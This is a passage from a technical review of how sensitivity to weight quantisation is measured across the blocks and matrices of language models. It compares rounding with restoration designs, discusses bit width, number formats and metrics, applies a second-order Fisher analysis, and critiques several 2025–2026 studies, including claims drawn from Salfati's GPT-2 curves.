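The reverse design starts with every block quantised, restores one block to full precision and measures the improvement. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) applies it to nine models and reports each improvement as a share of the quality lost to quantisation, a measure called restoration recovery. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) applies both designs to groups of blocks.

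*Q-PACE* (2026), a method for choosing bit widths during training, includes a simple formula for the loss under each design. One formula adds a term to the full-precision loss for every rounded layer. The other starts from the loss of the fully rounded model and subtracts a term for every layer left unrounded. If the effects of different blocks added up, both designs would give the same map. In a made-up model where they don't, with blocks A, B and C, rounding A always raises the loss by 0.3 nats. Rounding B or C alone raises it by 0.1, but rounding both raises it by 0.6, because each can partly compensate for the other.

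| | Loss added by rounding only this block | Loss removed by restoring only this block |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Rounding all three costs 0.9. Block A is the most sensitive by the first measure and the least by the second.

In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) rounded each of the 32 blocks of Llama-3-8B to 3 bits in turn, and also rounded the whole model, so their figures can be used to check how well the effects add up in real models. Converted from perplexity to loss, the 32 separate increases sum to about 1.36 nats, but rounding the whole model increased loss by about 1.89. For Qwen2.5-7B, the sum is 2.32 and the joint increase is 2.50. These comparisons are rough because the single-block runs used a smaller sample of text, but they suggest that rounding all the blocks together increases loss by more than the sum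 of the separate increases, by nearly 40% in Llama. *You Had One Job* (2025) likewise warns against using scores from one-at-a-time rounding to choose the best joint quantisation.

Restoration is the better test for deciding which blocks should get a few extra bits, because it measures each block alongside the quantised blocks it will run with. For locating a prediction, rounding one block is better, because the other blocks still behave as they do in the original model. Restoration starts from a quantised model, which may no longer make the prediction under study if it is badly damaged.

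### Choices that change the map

The most important choice is the number of bits. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that, for most blocks, the loss hardly changed once the block had 6 to 8 bits, so a map at 8 bits is nearly flat and shows how the model responds to a small disturbance. At 2 bits each weight can take only four values. Rounding then comes close to deleting the block, so the map shows how well the model works without most of what the block learned.

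The format also matters at a fixed number of bits. The method described earlier spaces its values evenly. A 4-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so its values are closer together near zero. Two such formats are in use. MXFP4 gives each group of 32 weights a shared scale that must be a power of two, and NVFP4 uses groups of 16 with finer scales.

Group size also affects how sensitive a block appears. A block with a few outliers will look more sensitive when each row has a single scale than when each small group of weights has its own. In *SliderQuant*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of group size on a whole model. With Llama2-7B's weights stored in 2 bits, perplexity was 9.59 with one scale per row, 9.15 with groups of 128 and 8.20 with groups of 32.

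Rounding activations as well as weights can cause enough error to hide every other effect. Wickramasinghe and colleagues rounded all of Llama3-8B's weights and activations to 8 bits. Perplexity rose from 5.50 to 5.60 when they first scaled down the largest activations, and to 608,566 when they didn't. A sensitivity map that includes activations therefore depends heavily on how the method handles a few extreme values in a block's input.

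The rounding method can also hide part of a block's sensitivity. Wang, Xue and colleagues deliberately used round-to-nearest for their maps. With GPTQ, a low score might mean either that the block tolerates errors or that the method corrected them well.

Most sensitivity maps are based on Wikipedia text. Wang, Xue and colleagues compared such a map with one based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared the block rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was −0.08 for Llama-3-8B and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the rankings were almost unrelated. They conclude that perplexity on Wikipedia does not identify the blocks that matter most for reasoning, which they place in the middle of the network.

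The data are too noisy to support this. Rounding a single block of Llama-3-8B, other than the last, changed the loss by between −1.08% and +2.20% on the mathematics problems and by between −8.84% and +8.23% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Rounding block 1 to 3 bits thus appeared to make the model much better at science. Wang, Xue and colleagues suggest that rounding may act as a helpful regulariser, but each figure comes from only 64 samples. Random variation would produce both these improvements and correlations near zero.

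All these maps average over many positions and many kinds of prediction, whereas a direct contribution is measured for one prediction on one prompt. To compare the two fairly, one should measure how rounding the block changes that same prediction, rather than use the block's score from a map of Wikipedia text.

### Loss, perplexity, KL divergence and accuracy

Wickramasinghe and colleagues measure the loss because perplexity exaggerates severe damage. If the loss doubles from 2 to 4 nats, perplexity rises from 7.4 to 54.6. Using perplexity widens the differences between blocks but doesn't change their order on the same text. Perplexities from different papers are often not comparable. *QuBLAST* reports a perplexity of 5.50 for the full-precision Llama-3-8B on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, while *Beyond Activation Alignment* reports 7.25.

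KL divergence can rank layers in a different order from loss, because it also counts changes that happen to improve the loss. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026) compares the two measures on models that combine attention with state-space layers, rounding one layer at a time to 8 bits. The rankings agreed closely, with an average tau of 0.79, but about one pair of layers in ten still came out in the opposite order.

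Very small divergences are also hard to compute. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, rounded single layers of a 28-layer model to 8 bits and found true divergences between 0.000036 and 0.00026. The standard formula subtracts nearly equal numbers, and in 16-bit arithmetic numbers near 1 carry rounding errors of about 0.0005, so the result is mostly noise. PyTorch gave a negative divergence for 24 of the 28 layers. Setting negative results to zero, the usual remedy, leaves the positive errors in place, and some pairs of layers still come out in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues instead compute the divergence directly from the logits, using a formula whose terms can't be negative.

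Task accuracy is closest to what users care about, but it is coarse. With 200 questions, the smallest possible change is half a percentage point. *You Had One Job* measures how far a task score falls when one layer is quantised to 4 bits, and records any improvement as zero. This keeps the scores non-negative, which is convenient for allocating bits, but it removes random gains while keeping random losses.

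### QuBLAST: sensitive early blocks

Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured per-block quantisation sensitivity on WikiText-2 in Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Falcon H1R-7B, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers. In each model, only a few blocks raised the loss sharply when quantised to 2 to 4 bits. Blocks 0 to 2 were among the most sensitive in all four models. The final blocks were also sensitive in several cases, but generally less so than the first ones, and the middle blocks were the least sensitive.

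They then used the maps to choose a bit width for each block. For each block, they ruled out any setting that raised the loss by more than a threshold. They then searched the remaining combinations for the smallest model whose perplexity stayed within 5% of the original. Thresholds of 2% and 5% led to the same final choice. The chosen models needed 40% to 45.2% less memory.

This is weaker evidence for the value of the maps than it seems. Rounding to 8 bits everywhere already saves nearly half the memory, and it sometimes beat the mixed assignment in a test that also rounded activations. For Qwen3-8B, uniform 8-bit rounding gave a perplexity of 8.51 and a size of 8.8 GB, while the smallest mixed configuration gave 8.73 and 9.9 GB. Falcon showed the same pattern. For Llama and Mistral, the mixed models were slightly larger and had perplexities lower by 0.03 and 0.01. These results are what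 one would expect if differences between blocks are large at 2 to 4 bits and almost vanish at 8. Uniform rounding brought Qwen3-8B below its full-precision perplexity of 8.60, so lower perplexity here doesn't mean that the output stayed closer to the original.

### Four-bit floating point in three sizes of Qwen

Cim, Kandemir and Topcu (2026), in *Diagnosing FP4 Inference*, compared MXFP4 and NVFP4 on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. An attention part in these models has query, key, value and output matrices. The MLP has three matrices: up and gate read the residual stream, and down writes the result back to it. The methods section describes rounding one type of matrix at a time, but the published tables report restoration. They start from the fully rounded model and give the fall in perplexity on WikiText-2 when one type of matrix returns to 16 bits in every block. For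 MXFP4 the results were:

| Matrix restored | 0.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 36.71 | 7.31 | 6.02 |
| Down | −7.92 | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| Up | −8.25 | −0.31 | −0.24 |
| Gate | −5.47 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Value | −5.26 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Output | −4.94 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Key | −3.25 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Query | −1.98 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

The MLP matrices rank first in all three sizes, and also under NVFP4, where the gains are smaller. The gains can't be read as shares of the damage, because in the 0.5B model they sum to 37.07, more than the entire perplexity of the rounded model. Most of this excess arises because perplexity is exponential in the loss. Converted to loss, the seven gains sum to about 1.11 nats, which would lower the perplexity to roughly 12.

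Cim and colleagues conclude that MLP matrices are the most sensitive, but these matrices are also much bigger. In Qwen2.5-7B, each has 37 times as many weights as the value matrix, yet restoring the down matrix helped only about three times as much as restoring the value matrix. Per weight, the value matrix is therefore about eleven times as sensitive as the down matrix. Total sensitivity is useful for finding where most of the damage arises, but sensitivity per weight is better for deciding where to add bits. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite order for Qwen3-8B, with key and value matrices most sensitive and the MLP least. The two studies use different models, number formats and ways of estimating sensitivity, any of which could contribute to the conflict.

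For the maps across depth, Cim and colleagues restored one matrix in one block at a time. In the 0.5B model, which has blocks 0 to 23, the location of peak sensitivity depended on the number format. The gate matrix was most sensitive in blocks 0 to 2 under MXFP4, but in block 23 under NVFP4. The model and text were the same for both formats, so an early peak under MXFP4 can't by itself show that early blocks contribute more to the model's predictions. Restoring the attention output matrix of block 1 lowered the MXFP4 perplexity by 2.14, or 5.8%, and no other matrix showed a comparable effect.

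In the 7B model, the last block (27) was the most sensitive for all three MLP matrices under both formats. Restoring its down matrix lowered perplexity by 3.0% under MXFP4 and 0.47% under NVFP4. In the 14B model under MXFP4, restoring some early blocks made perplexity worse. One explanation is that errors in different blocks partly cancel, so correcting one exposes another.

### Salfati's curve for GPT-2

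Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, goes further and reads a sensitivity map as a division of labour. The paper comes from fraQtl AI Research, which also works on compression, and covers the smallest GPT-2, with 12 blocks, and Mistral 7B, with 32. Salfati rounded the attention part or the MLP of one GPT-2 block at a time to 2 bits and measured the KL divergence on WikiText-2:

| GPT-2 blocks | Attention rounded | MLP rounded | Salfati's label |
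|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 1.1 | Context building |
| 2–4 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–2.1 | Feature construction |
| 5–9 | 0.09–0.26 | 0.09–0.29 | Refinement |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.18 | Prediction assembly |

The curve is high at the start, low in the middle and higher again at the end. Salfati calls this rounding "destruction", which is fair because a divergence of 4.7 is more than ten thousand times the largest value that Yang and colleagues found for a layer at 8 bits, although they used a different model.

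The phase boundaries vary within the paper. Elsewhere, Salfati divides the same model into blocks 0–2, 3–6, 7–10 and 11, and describes blocks 0–2 as dominated by attention, but the table places block 2 in a group dominated by the MLP. The table assigns no phase to blocks 1 and 10.

The labels are based on a block's position, how much the output changes when the block is damaged, and whether attention or the MLP accounts for more of that change. None of these shows what the block computes. To support "prediction assembly", we would need evidence that the attention part of block 11 writes much of the winning token's logit or combines candidates from earlier blocks. Salfati measured neither its direct contributions to the logits nor the effect of copying its output between prompts.

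The same curve could have other explanations. Damage to block 7 passes through four more blocks that could compensate for it, and GPT-2 Small is known to have backup and suppression heads that respond to damage. Block 11 has no later block to compensate for its errors, so the curve could rise at the end even if block 11 contributed no more to the prediction than block 7. All eleven later blocks depend on block 0's output, so errors in its output would do severe damage whether block 0 builds context or just puts the embeddings into a form the other blocks can use.

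The rounding may also have distorted the weights of some blocks more than others. If the weights of blocks 0 and 11 include larger outliers, four values will represent them less accurately, and the unequal errors could produce the same curve. The size of the groups that share a scale would affect this, but the methodology section doesn't give it. Adding random errors of equal size to every block would be a useful control, but Salfati reports none for the weights. Part of the peak at block 11 could also reflect a change in the model's confidence rather than in its preferred token.

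Matrix size doesn't explain why attention dominates the quantisation sensitivity of block 11. GPT-2's MLPs have twice as many weights as its attention parts, so size alone should make the MLP more sensitive. The result doesn't show what the attention part does.

Shao and colleagues also divide models into functional stages, but their evidence doesn't depend on how rounding affects each block. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct the same question in two languages and compared the residual vectors at each depth. The vectors grew more alike towards the middle blocks and less alike near the end, while different questions in one language showed the reverse. This supports a middle stage that depends more on content than on language, though calling it "reasoning" goes beyond this evidence.

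### Linear maps and exit heads in the same paper

For Mistral, Salfati instead fitted a linear map from each block's input to what the block adds to the residual stream. The $R^2$ of the fit rose from 0.17 at block 0 to 0.45 at block 5, 0.58 at block 15, 0.64 at block 25 and 0.93 at block 31. Salfati concludes that early blocks construct features nonlinearly and late blocks refine them almost linearly. For GPT-2, Salfati reports about 0.95 at the same five block numbers, but GPT-2 has no blocks 15, 25 or 31, so these values can't all be measurements of individual blocks.

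Replacing block 31 of Mistral with a linear map 34 times smaller raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151, because the errors accumulated and each new map received inputs unlike those it had been fitted to. A good linear fit therefore describes how a block behaves when the rest of the model is unchanged. It is also weak evidence of the block's importance, since a linear step such as the unembedding can decide a prediction.

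The paper's main finding is another reason for caution. When Salfati projected GPT-2's residual stream onto its eight directions of highest variance, which hold about 95% of the variance, perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. The directions that matter to the output are evidently not the ones with the most variance. Because $R^2$ is a share of variance, a map with an $R^2$ of 0.93 could miss much of what matters, and one with a low $R^2$ could capture it. Replacing the block and measuring perplexity is the better test, but for single blocks the paper reports it only for block 31.

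The two lines of evidence also lead to different descriptions of the last block, as "prediction assembly" in GPT-2 and near-linear refinement in Mistral. Salfati recommends protecting early blocks and compressing late ones more aggressively, which fits the linear maps but not the peak at GPT-2's last block. Another experiment gives a reason not to split matrices into two factors before rounding. The errors in the two factors multiply, and in GPT-2 this gave 2 to 25 times the error of rounding the matrix directly to 4 bits.

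The exit heads are trained readouts, similar in purpose to the tuned lens. Salfati attached a normalisation and a linear layer after three of Mistral's blocks and counted how often the readout's top token matched the full model's:

| After block | Before training | After 500 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

The gain from training the head shows that the middle of the model holds information about the next token in a form that the final unembedding can't decode. As with any trained readout, some of that gain may come from the head doing computation that the model does later.

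Salfati also infers that about 30% of tokens are easy to predict, and cites GPT-2 as independent confirmation. In GPT-2, 30.1% of tokens had a low divergence when blocks 8 to 11 were reduced to 2 bits. The match with Mistral's 30.2% looks like a coincidence. The Mistral figure would have been 40% at block 23, and longer training on more text and other models raised agreement to between 35% and 53%. The GPT-2 figure depends on what counts as low, which the paper defines as below the median. That should include half the tokens, not 30%. Stopping early also worked badly in practice. Even when Mistral stopped only where an exit head was at least 95% confident, perplexity rose from 11.32 to 15.63 and computation fell by 6.4%.

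### Where the maps agree and where they differ

Wang, Li and colleagues provide the broadest set of per-layer sensitivity measurements. They quantised the weights and activations of one layer at a time to 4 bits in six Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With three different methods, quantising the first and last layers damaged the models most, and quantising the middle layers damaged them least.

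| | Models | Rounding | Most sensitive blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickramasinghe and colleagues | Four, 7–8B | Weights, 2–4 bits | 0–2, then sometimes the last |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Six, 7–32B | Weights and activations, 4 bits | First and last |
| Wang, Xue and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Weights, 3 bits | Last, by far |
| Cim and colleagues | Qwen2.5, three sizes | 4-bit floating point, restoration | Often the last; early ones too under MXFP4 |
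| Salfati | GPT-2 | Weights, 2 bits | First, with a smaller peak at the last |

The most consistent result is that the middle blocks tolerate quantisation. This holds at several bit widths and in models from different developers. Lad and colleagues found the same pattern when they deleted blocks, so it isn't specific to quantisation.

The sensitivity maps differ at the first and last blocks, even for the same model. In Llama-3-8B, Wickramasinghe and colleagues found the first blocks the most sensitive. Wang, Xue and colleagues found that rounding the last block raised perplexity by 131%, compared with 5.2% for block 1, the next highest, and 1.7% for block 0. Apart from the last block and block 1, their map is almost flat, and four of its eight most sensitive blocks lie between 16 and 21, so it doesn't really fit their description of sensitivity concentrated at both ends.

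Results for Qwen2.5-7B are more consistent. Three groups using different kinds of rounding all found its last block highly sensitive, and Wang, Xue and colleagues found that quantising that block raised perplexity by 576%. Results for GPT-2 are less settled. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) calculates a sensitivity score from attention instead of measuring the change in output, and in GPT-2 this score peaks at block 3, not at either end. In Mistral the same score rises towards the final blocks, whereas Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured the highest losses for the first blocks.

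## Why a block is sensitive to rounding

A block's sensitivity score depends on how large an error rounding introduces into the block and how strongly the model's output responds to that error. The size of the error depends on the number format and on the distribution of the block's weights, which can differ between blocks for reasons unrelated to any prediction. Only the strength of the response gives information about the block's part in the model's output.

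### The leading term of the divergence

Put all the model's weights into one long vector, and let $d$ be the vector of their rounding errors. The KL divergence $D(d)$ between the original output and the rounded one is zero when $d = 0$ and never negative, so $d = 0$ is a minimum and the slope there must be zero. The algebra agrees. Let $p(t)$ be the original probability of token $t$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of $\log p(t)$ with respect to the weights. The first-order term of the divergence is $-\sum_t p(t)\,g_t\cdot d$. But $p(t)\,g_t$ is the gradient of $p(t)$ itself, and because the probabilities always sum to one, their gradients sum to zero. The leading term is therefore the second-order one:

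$$D(d) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top}F\,d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t p(t)\,(g_t\cdot d)^2, \qquad F = \sum_t p(t)\,g_t\,g_t^{\top}.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Since $g_t\cdot d$ is roughly the change in a token's log-probability, the divergence is about half the average squared change, with more weight on likely tokens. Doubling the error quadruples the divergence. *FIMA-Q* (2025) derives the same expression for vision transformers, where $d$ is the error in a block's output instead of its weights.

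*Align, Then Correct* (2026) notes that existing quantisation methods drop the first-order term of the change in loss because they assume that training has converged, which would make the gradient zero. Even if training has converged, the gradient is zero only on average over the training data. It is usually not zero on a particular sample of Wikipedia, so a small rounding error can lower the loss on that sample. This may be why Qwen3-8B had slightly lower perplexity after 8-bit rounding than at full precision.

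The expansion is older than language models. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, trace it to two pruning methods from 1989 and 1992, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon. HAWQ applied it to the choice of bit widths in 2019. Its successor HAWQ-V2, in the form that *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* gives, scores a block with weights $W$ at $b$ bits as

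$$\Omega(b) = \text{Tr}(H)\,\big\|Q_b(W) - W\big\|^2,$$

where $Q_b$ is the rounding and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss. The trace measures the response and the squared distance measures the error. Multiplying them is reasonable if the error points in no particular direction.

However, the direction of the logit error can matter a great deal. If rounding raises every logit by 0.5, the logit error is large but the KL divergence is zero. An error on a token with a probability of one in a million also barely changes the divergence. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) reports that storing a Phi model's unembedding differently increased the total logit error after rounding but reduced the KL divergence.

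### Rounding the toy model

In the toy model without normalisation, the final score is 4.0, and block 1 affects it only through block 2. Suppose rounding shrinks one block's output by 20%. If the score is the logit difference between two tokens, the formula reduces to half of $p(1-p)$ times the squared change in score, where $p$ is 0.982. For all three blocks together, the formula uses the sum of the separate changes, −1.4, instead of the actual change, −1.28, because it approximates the score as linear in the errors.

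| Output shrunk by 20% | Direct contribution before | Final score | Change in score | KL divergence | Second-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0 | 3.4 | −0.6 | 0.0039 | 0.0032 |
| Block 2 | 4.5 | 3.1 | −0.9 | 0.0097 | 0.0072 |
| Block 3 | −0.5 | 4.1 | +0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| All three | 4.0 | 2.72 | −1.28 | 0.0226 | 0.0173 |

Each single-block change is a fifth of the block's total effect, so block 1 is sensitive even though its direct contribution is zero. Squaring the change removes its sign, so the divergence doesn't show that damaging block 3 helps the answer.

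Rounding may not shrink every block's output by the same proportion. If block 2's weights rounded twice as accurately, its output would shrink by 10%, the score would fall by 0.45 and the divergence would be 0.0021. Block 1 would then be the most sensitive block, even though the original model would be the same.

The separate divergences sum to 0.0137, well short of the 0.0226 from damaging all three blocks together. For errors $d_1$ and $d_2$ in two blocks, the formula gives

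$$\tfrac{1}{2}(d_1+d_2)^{\top}F\,(d_1+d_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}d_1^{\top}F\,d_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}d_2^{\top}F\,d_2 + d_1^{\top}F\,d_2.$$

Rounding one block at a time measures only the single-block terms. The cross term for two blocks is positive when their errors push the log-probabilities the same way, as in blocks 1 and 2, and negative when they oppose each other. In the toy model, the single-block terms sum to about 0.010 and the cross terms add 0.007. Higher-order terms account for the rest of the joint damage.

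Inside an attention part, cross terms can cancel the damage from rounding completely, because attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through their product. In an example adapted from *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role*, rounding makes a head's query weights 10% too large and its key weights 9.1% too small. Either error alone would change the attention scores, but together they cancel, because 1.1 × 0.909 ≈ 1.

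### How well the formula predicts real rounding

The Fisher matrix of a model with 8 billion weights has 8 billion rows, so nobody computes all of it. Lu and Ni ran each model on text it had written, took the gradient for each sequence, and kept only the diagonal of $F$, which ignores every cross term, including those between weights in the same weight matrix. They then rounded the whole model and compared the measured KL divergence with the prediction.

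The formula was very accurate for relative comparisons. When an eighth, a quarter, a half and then all of the rounding error was added to the weights of Qwen3-8B, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence stayed within 5% of constant, so even 4-bit errors were small enough for the second-order term to dominate. Stochastic rounding rounds a weight up with probability proportional to its distance from the lower grid value, and down otherwise. Using it instead of round-to-nearest multiplied the divergence by 2.25, compared with a predicted 2.28.

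Absolute predictions were less reliable because a few extreme sequences dominated the averages. After Lu and Ni dropped the top 5% of sequences, their predictions were within 15% of the measured value in ten of twelve comparisons on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2-7B. The other two comparisons were both on 4-bit OLMo-2, where the measured divergence was 1.35 times the prediction. That ratio fell to 1.05 when they scaled the rounding error down to an eighth, which suggests that higher-order terms caused the gap.

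The formula failed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. With 8-bit weights, the measured divergence was 4.1 times the prediction, and when the rounding error was scaled down to a quarter, it was 27 times the prediction. A small error can switch a token to a different MLP, which makes the output jump in a way that no smooth expansion can describe. Sensitivity maps of such models may partly show where the choice between MLPs is nearly tied.

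For Qwen3-32B at 4 bits, the measured divergence was 5.18 times the prediction. Nearly all of the gap came from the down matrix in the last block. Lu and Ni rounded that matrix alone and got a divergence of 196 nats per 256-token sequence, slightly more than the 193 from rounding the whole model. Rounding everything except that matrix gave 27. The excess came mainly from two of the matrix's 25,600 input columns, where the rounding errors happened to align with the gradient. Stochastic rounding of the matrix to 4 bits removed the alignment and, in a test with a quarter of the full error, reduced the matrix's divergence fifteenfold.

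A per-block sensitivity map of this model using round-to-nearest would show a very large peak at the last block. That peak would be weak evidence that the prediction forms there, because most of it disappears when the same weights are rounded differently. The last down matrices of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2 had no such accidental alignment, so it doesn't explain sensitive last blocks in general.

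Lu and Ni's results also limit how much the cross terms can explain. In Qwen3-32B, the cross terms between matrices were no larger than they would be if each matrix's error had a random sign. In the toy model every error acts on the same score on one prompt, but real rounding errors have mixed signs and affect many predictions, so their cross terms largely cancel. The linearity theorem in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) also supports adding up the effects of each layer, because it links each layer's squared error to the rise in perplexity.

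At 2 or 3 bits the effects interact more. *CoopQ* (2025) assigns 2 or 4 bits to each layer using single-layer sensitivities and interactions between pairs of layers, and finds that both affect the loss. *ScaleBITS* (2026) restores one layer at a time in a 3-bit model, and finds that derivatives taken at full precision no longer describe the loss well. Derivatives taken near the quantised model were more useful for choosing which weights to protect. The excess joint damage in Llama-3-8B at 3 bits, nearly 40% above the sum of the damage from each block alone, could therefore come from higher-order terms as much as from the cross terms in the formula.

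### One large weight and its neighbours

The largest weight sets the scale for its whole group, as the earlier rounding example showed. Replacing the 0.75 in that example with an outlier of 3.0 makes the other four weights much less accurate:

| Weight | Recovered with a largest weight of 0.75 | Recovered with a largest weight of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
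| −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.0025 | 0.0265 |

These four weights have not changed, but their squared error is more than ten times as large. When values are rounded to evenly spaced levels, the average squared error is the squared scale divided by 12, so quadrupling the scale should multiply the average error by 16.

*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) describes the problem using the crest factor, which is the largest weight in a group divided by the group's root mean square. It is 1 when all the weights have the same size and reaches $\sqrt{G}$ when only one weight in a group of $G$ is nonzero. Jokar argues that better rounding can't remove the problem because the range of values is a property of the weights. Clipping the outlier would reduce the rounding error in the group's other weights, but outliers often carry information needed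 for the output.

Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman (2025), in *OptRot*, prove a bound that shows the same dependence. If a matrix $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns and receives inputs $x$, round-to-nearest with a single scale gives an output error of at most

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|(\hat W - W)\,x\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{m\,n\,w_{\max}^2}{(2^b-1)^2}\,\lambda_{\max},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight in absolute size and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of $x x^{\top}$. Doubling the largest weight quadruples the bound, and each extra bit cuts it to roughly a quarter. This is a worst case, so actual errors can be much smaller.

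The left side of the bound is the error that GPTQ is designed to minimise for each matrix. Gadhikar and colleagues obtain it by approximating the KL divergence as a sum of these errors. The approximation gives errors in all entries of a matrix's output equal weight, regardless of how later blocks process them. A method that uses this approximation can therefore reduce the size of the error well with little information about the response.

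### Weight error is a poor guide to sensitivity

In *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, Dewage, Pensky and De Silva tested whether rounding error alone determines sensitivity, in which case one could map sensitivity without running the model. Using round-to-nearest, they rounded one attention matrix at a time to 3 or 4 bits in nine models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated this with GPTQ in seven of them. Each of the 3,808 measurements pairs the relative error in a matrix's weights with the resulting change in perplexity.

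With round-to-nearest at 3 bits, the weight error usually explained little of the variation in perplexity across layers within each type of matrix (query, key, value or output). The median $R^2$ over 36 combinations of model and matrix type was 0.044. It was below 0.10 in 27 of them and above 0.5 in only one, the value matrices of LLaMA-1. In ten combinations, the weight error varied by less than 1.5% across layers while the change in perplexity varied substantially.

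This is good evidence that uneven weight error doesn't account for the differences between layers in these models. Error size could still matter, but it varies too little here to explain much, because most attention matrices round about equally well when each group of 128 weights has its own scale. Larger groups or fewer bits would probably make the errors vary more. The smallest perplexity changes may also be partly noise, since Dewage and colleagues measured them on only 16,384 tokens.

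They also report that a matrix's layer explains more variance than weight error does in every model, and more than matrix type does in seven of nine. The comparison with matrix type is misleading because there are many more layers than matrix types, and sorting measurements into more groups explains more variance by chance. A model with 32 layers has 128 measurements at 3 bits, four per layer. Sorting 128 unrelated numbers into 32 groups of four would explain about 24% of their variance by chance, and the median they found for layers was also 24%. Sorting by matrix type gives only four groups, which would explain about 2% by chance, but matrix type explained at least 14% in seven of the nine models. The evidence for an effect of matrix type is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an effect of layer.

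Rounding the value matrices did the most damage in seven models, causing 38–51% of the perplexity increase from rounding attention matrices. Dewage and colleagues suggest that errors in a value matrix go directly into the head's output, while errors in queries and keys first pass through the softmax. This fits their finding that weighting the errors by the size of the inputs raised the median $R^2$ from 0.06 to 0.20 for value matrices but made little difference for the others. Most of the variation remained unexplained.

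Adjusting a block to match what it originally computed, rather than its original weights, can also make the whole model worse. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* describes a version of Mistral-7B with an average of 4.3 bits per weight and a perplexity of 7.373. A further round of training, meant to adjust each block's quantised weights to reproduce its original attention, changed only block 0. It reduced the local error there by a factor of 4.6, but the perplexity of the whole model rose by a factor of 32.5, to 239.52.

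Six of block 0's seven matrices were quantised to only 2 bits, and its relative weight error was 1.015, so setting all its weights to zero would have given a smaller error. The local objective also measured mostly where the heads attended and very little of what they output, and the check on held-out text used the same objective. This was a single run on an unusually badly damaged block, so the size of the effect won't generalise. With 4 bits everywhere, the same procedure changed three blocks and raised perplexity by a factor of 1.6.

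In GPT-2 with 4-bit attention weights, the training moved the weights further from the originals, raising their relative error from 0.174 to 0.208. But the error in the attention output fell from 0.238 to 0.160, and perplexity improved. Distance from the original weights is evidently a poor measure of how much rounding has degraded a block.

### The same function with a different sensitivity

The most serious objection to a mechanistic reading of sensitivity is that one can change a block's sensitivity without changing anything the model computes. In most recent models, the MLP multiplies the outputs of its gate and up matrices together, channel by channel, and passes the result to the down matrix:

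$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. If we multiply one channel's row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by 4 and divide its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by 4, the two factors cancel, so the MLP's output is exactly the same for every input. All direct contributions, logit lens readouts and results of patching the residual stream therefore stay the same too.

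The rounding does change. Suppose the five weights with the outlier are part of a row of $W_{\text{down}}$, and the outlier of 3.0 reads the rescaled channel. Its weight becomes 0.75, and the channel's value becomes four times as large. If all five channels had a value of 1 before, the results are:

| | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier weight | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Value of its channel | 1 | 4 |
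| Scale at 4 bits | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Exact output | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Output after rounding | 2.80 | 3.10 |
| Error | −0.43 | −0.13 |

The outlier causes an error of −0.2 in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from its four neighbours, which now have a finer scale. The relative rounding error in $W_{\text{up}}$ does not change if each of its rows has its own scales, because multiplying a row by 4 multiplies its scales by 4 and leaves the stored codes unchanged.

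Someone could also create a new peak at block 12 in the sensitivity map by enlarging a few columns of that block's down matrix and shrinking the matching rows of its up matrix by the same factors. As long as the factors are powers of two, the original and altered models would have identical outputs and residual streams on every input at full precision, because multiplying a 16-bit floating-point number by a power of two is exact unless the result overflows or underflows. In an MLP without a gate, this works only if scaling the nonlinear function's input scales its output by the same factor. That is true of ReLU for positive factors, but not of the GELU in GPT-2.

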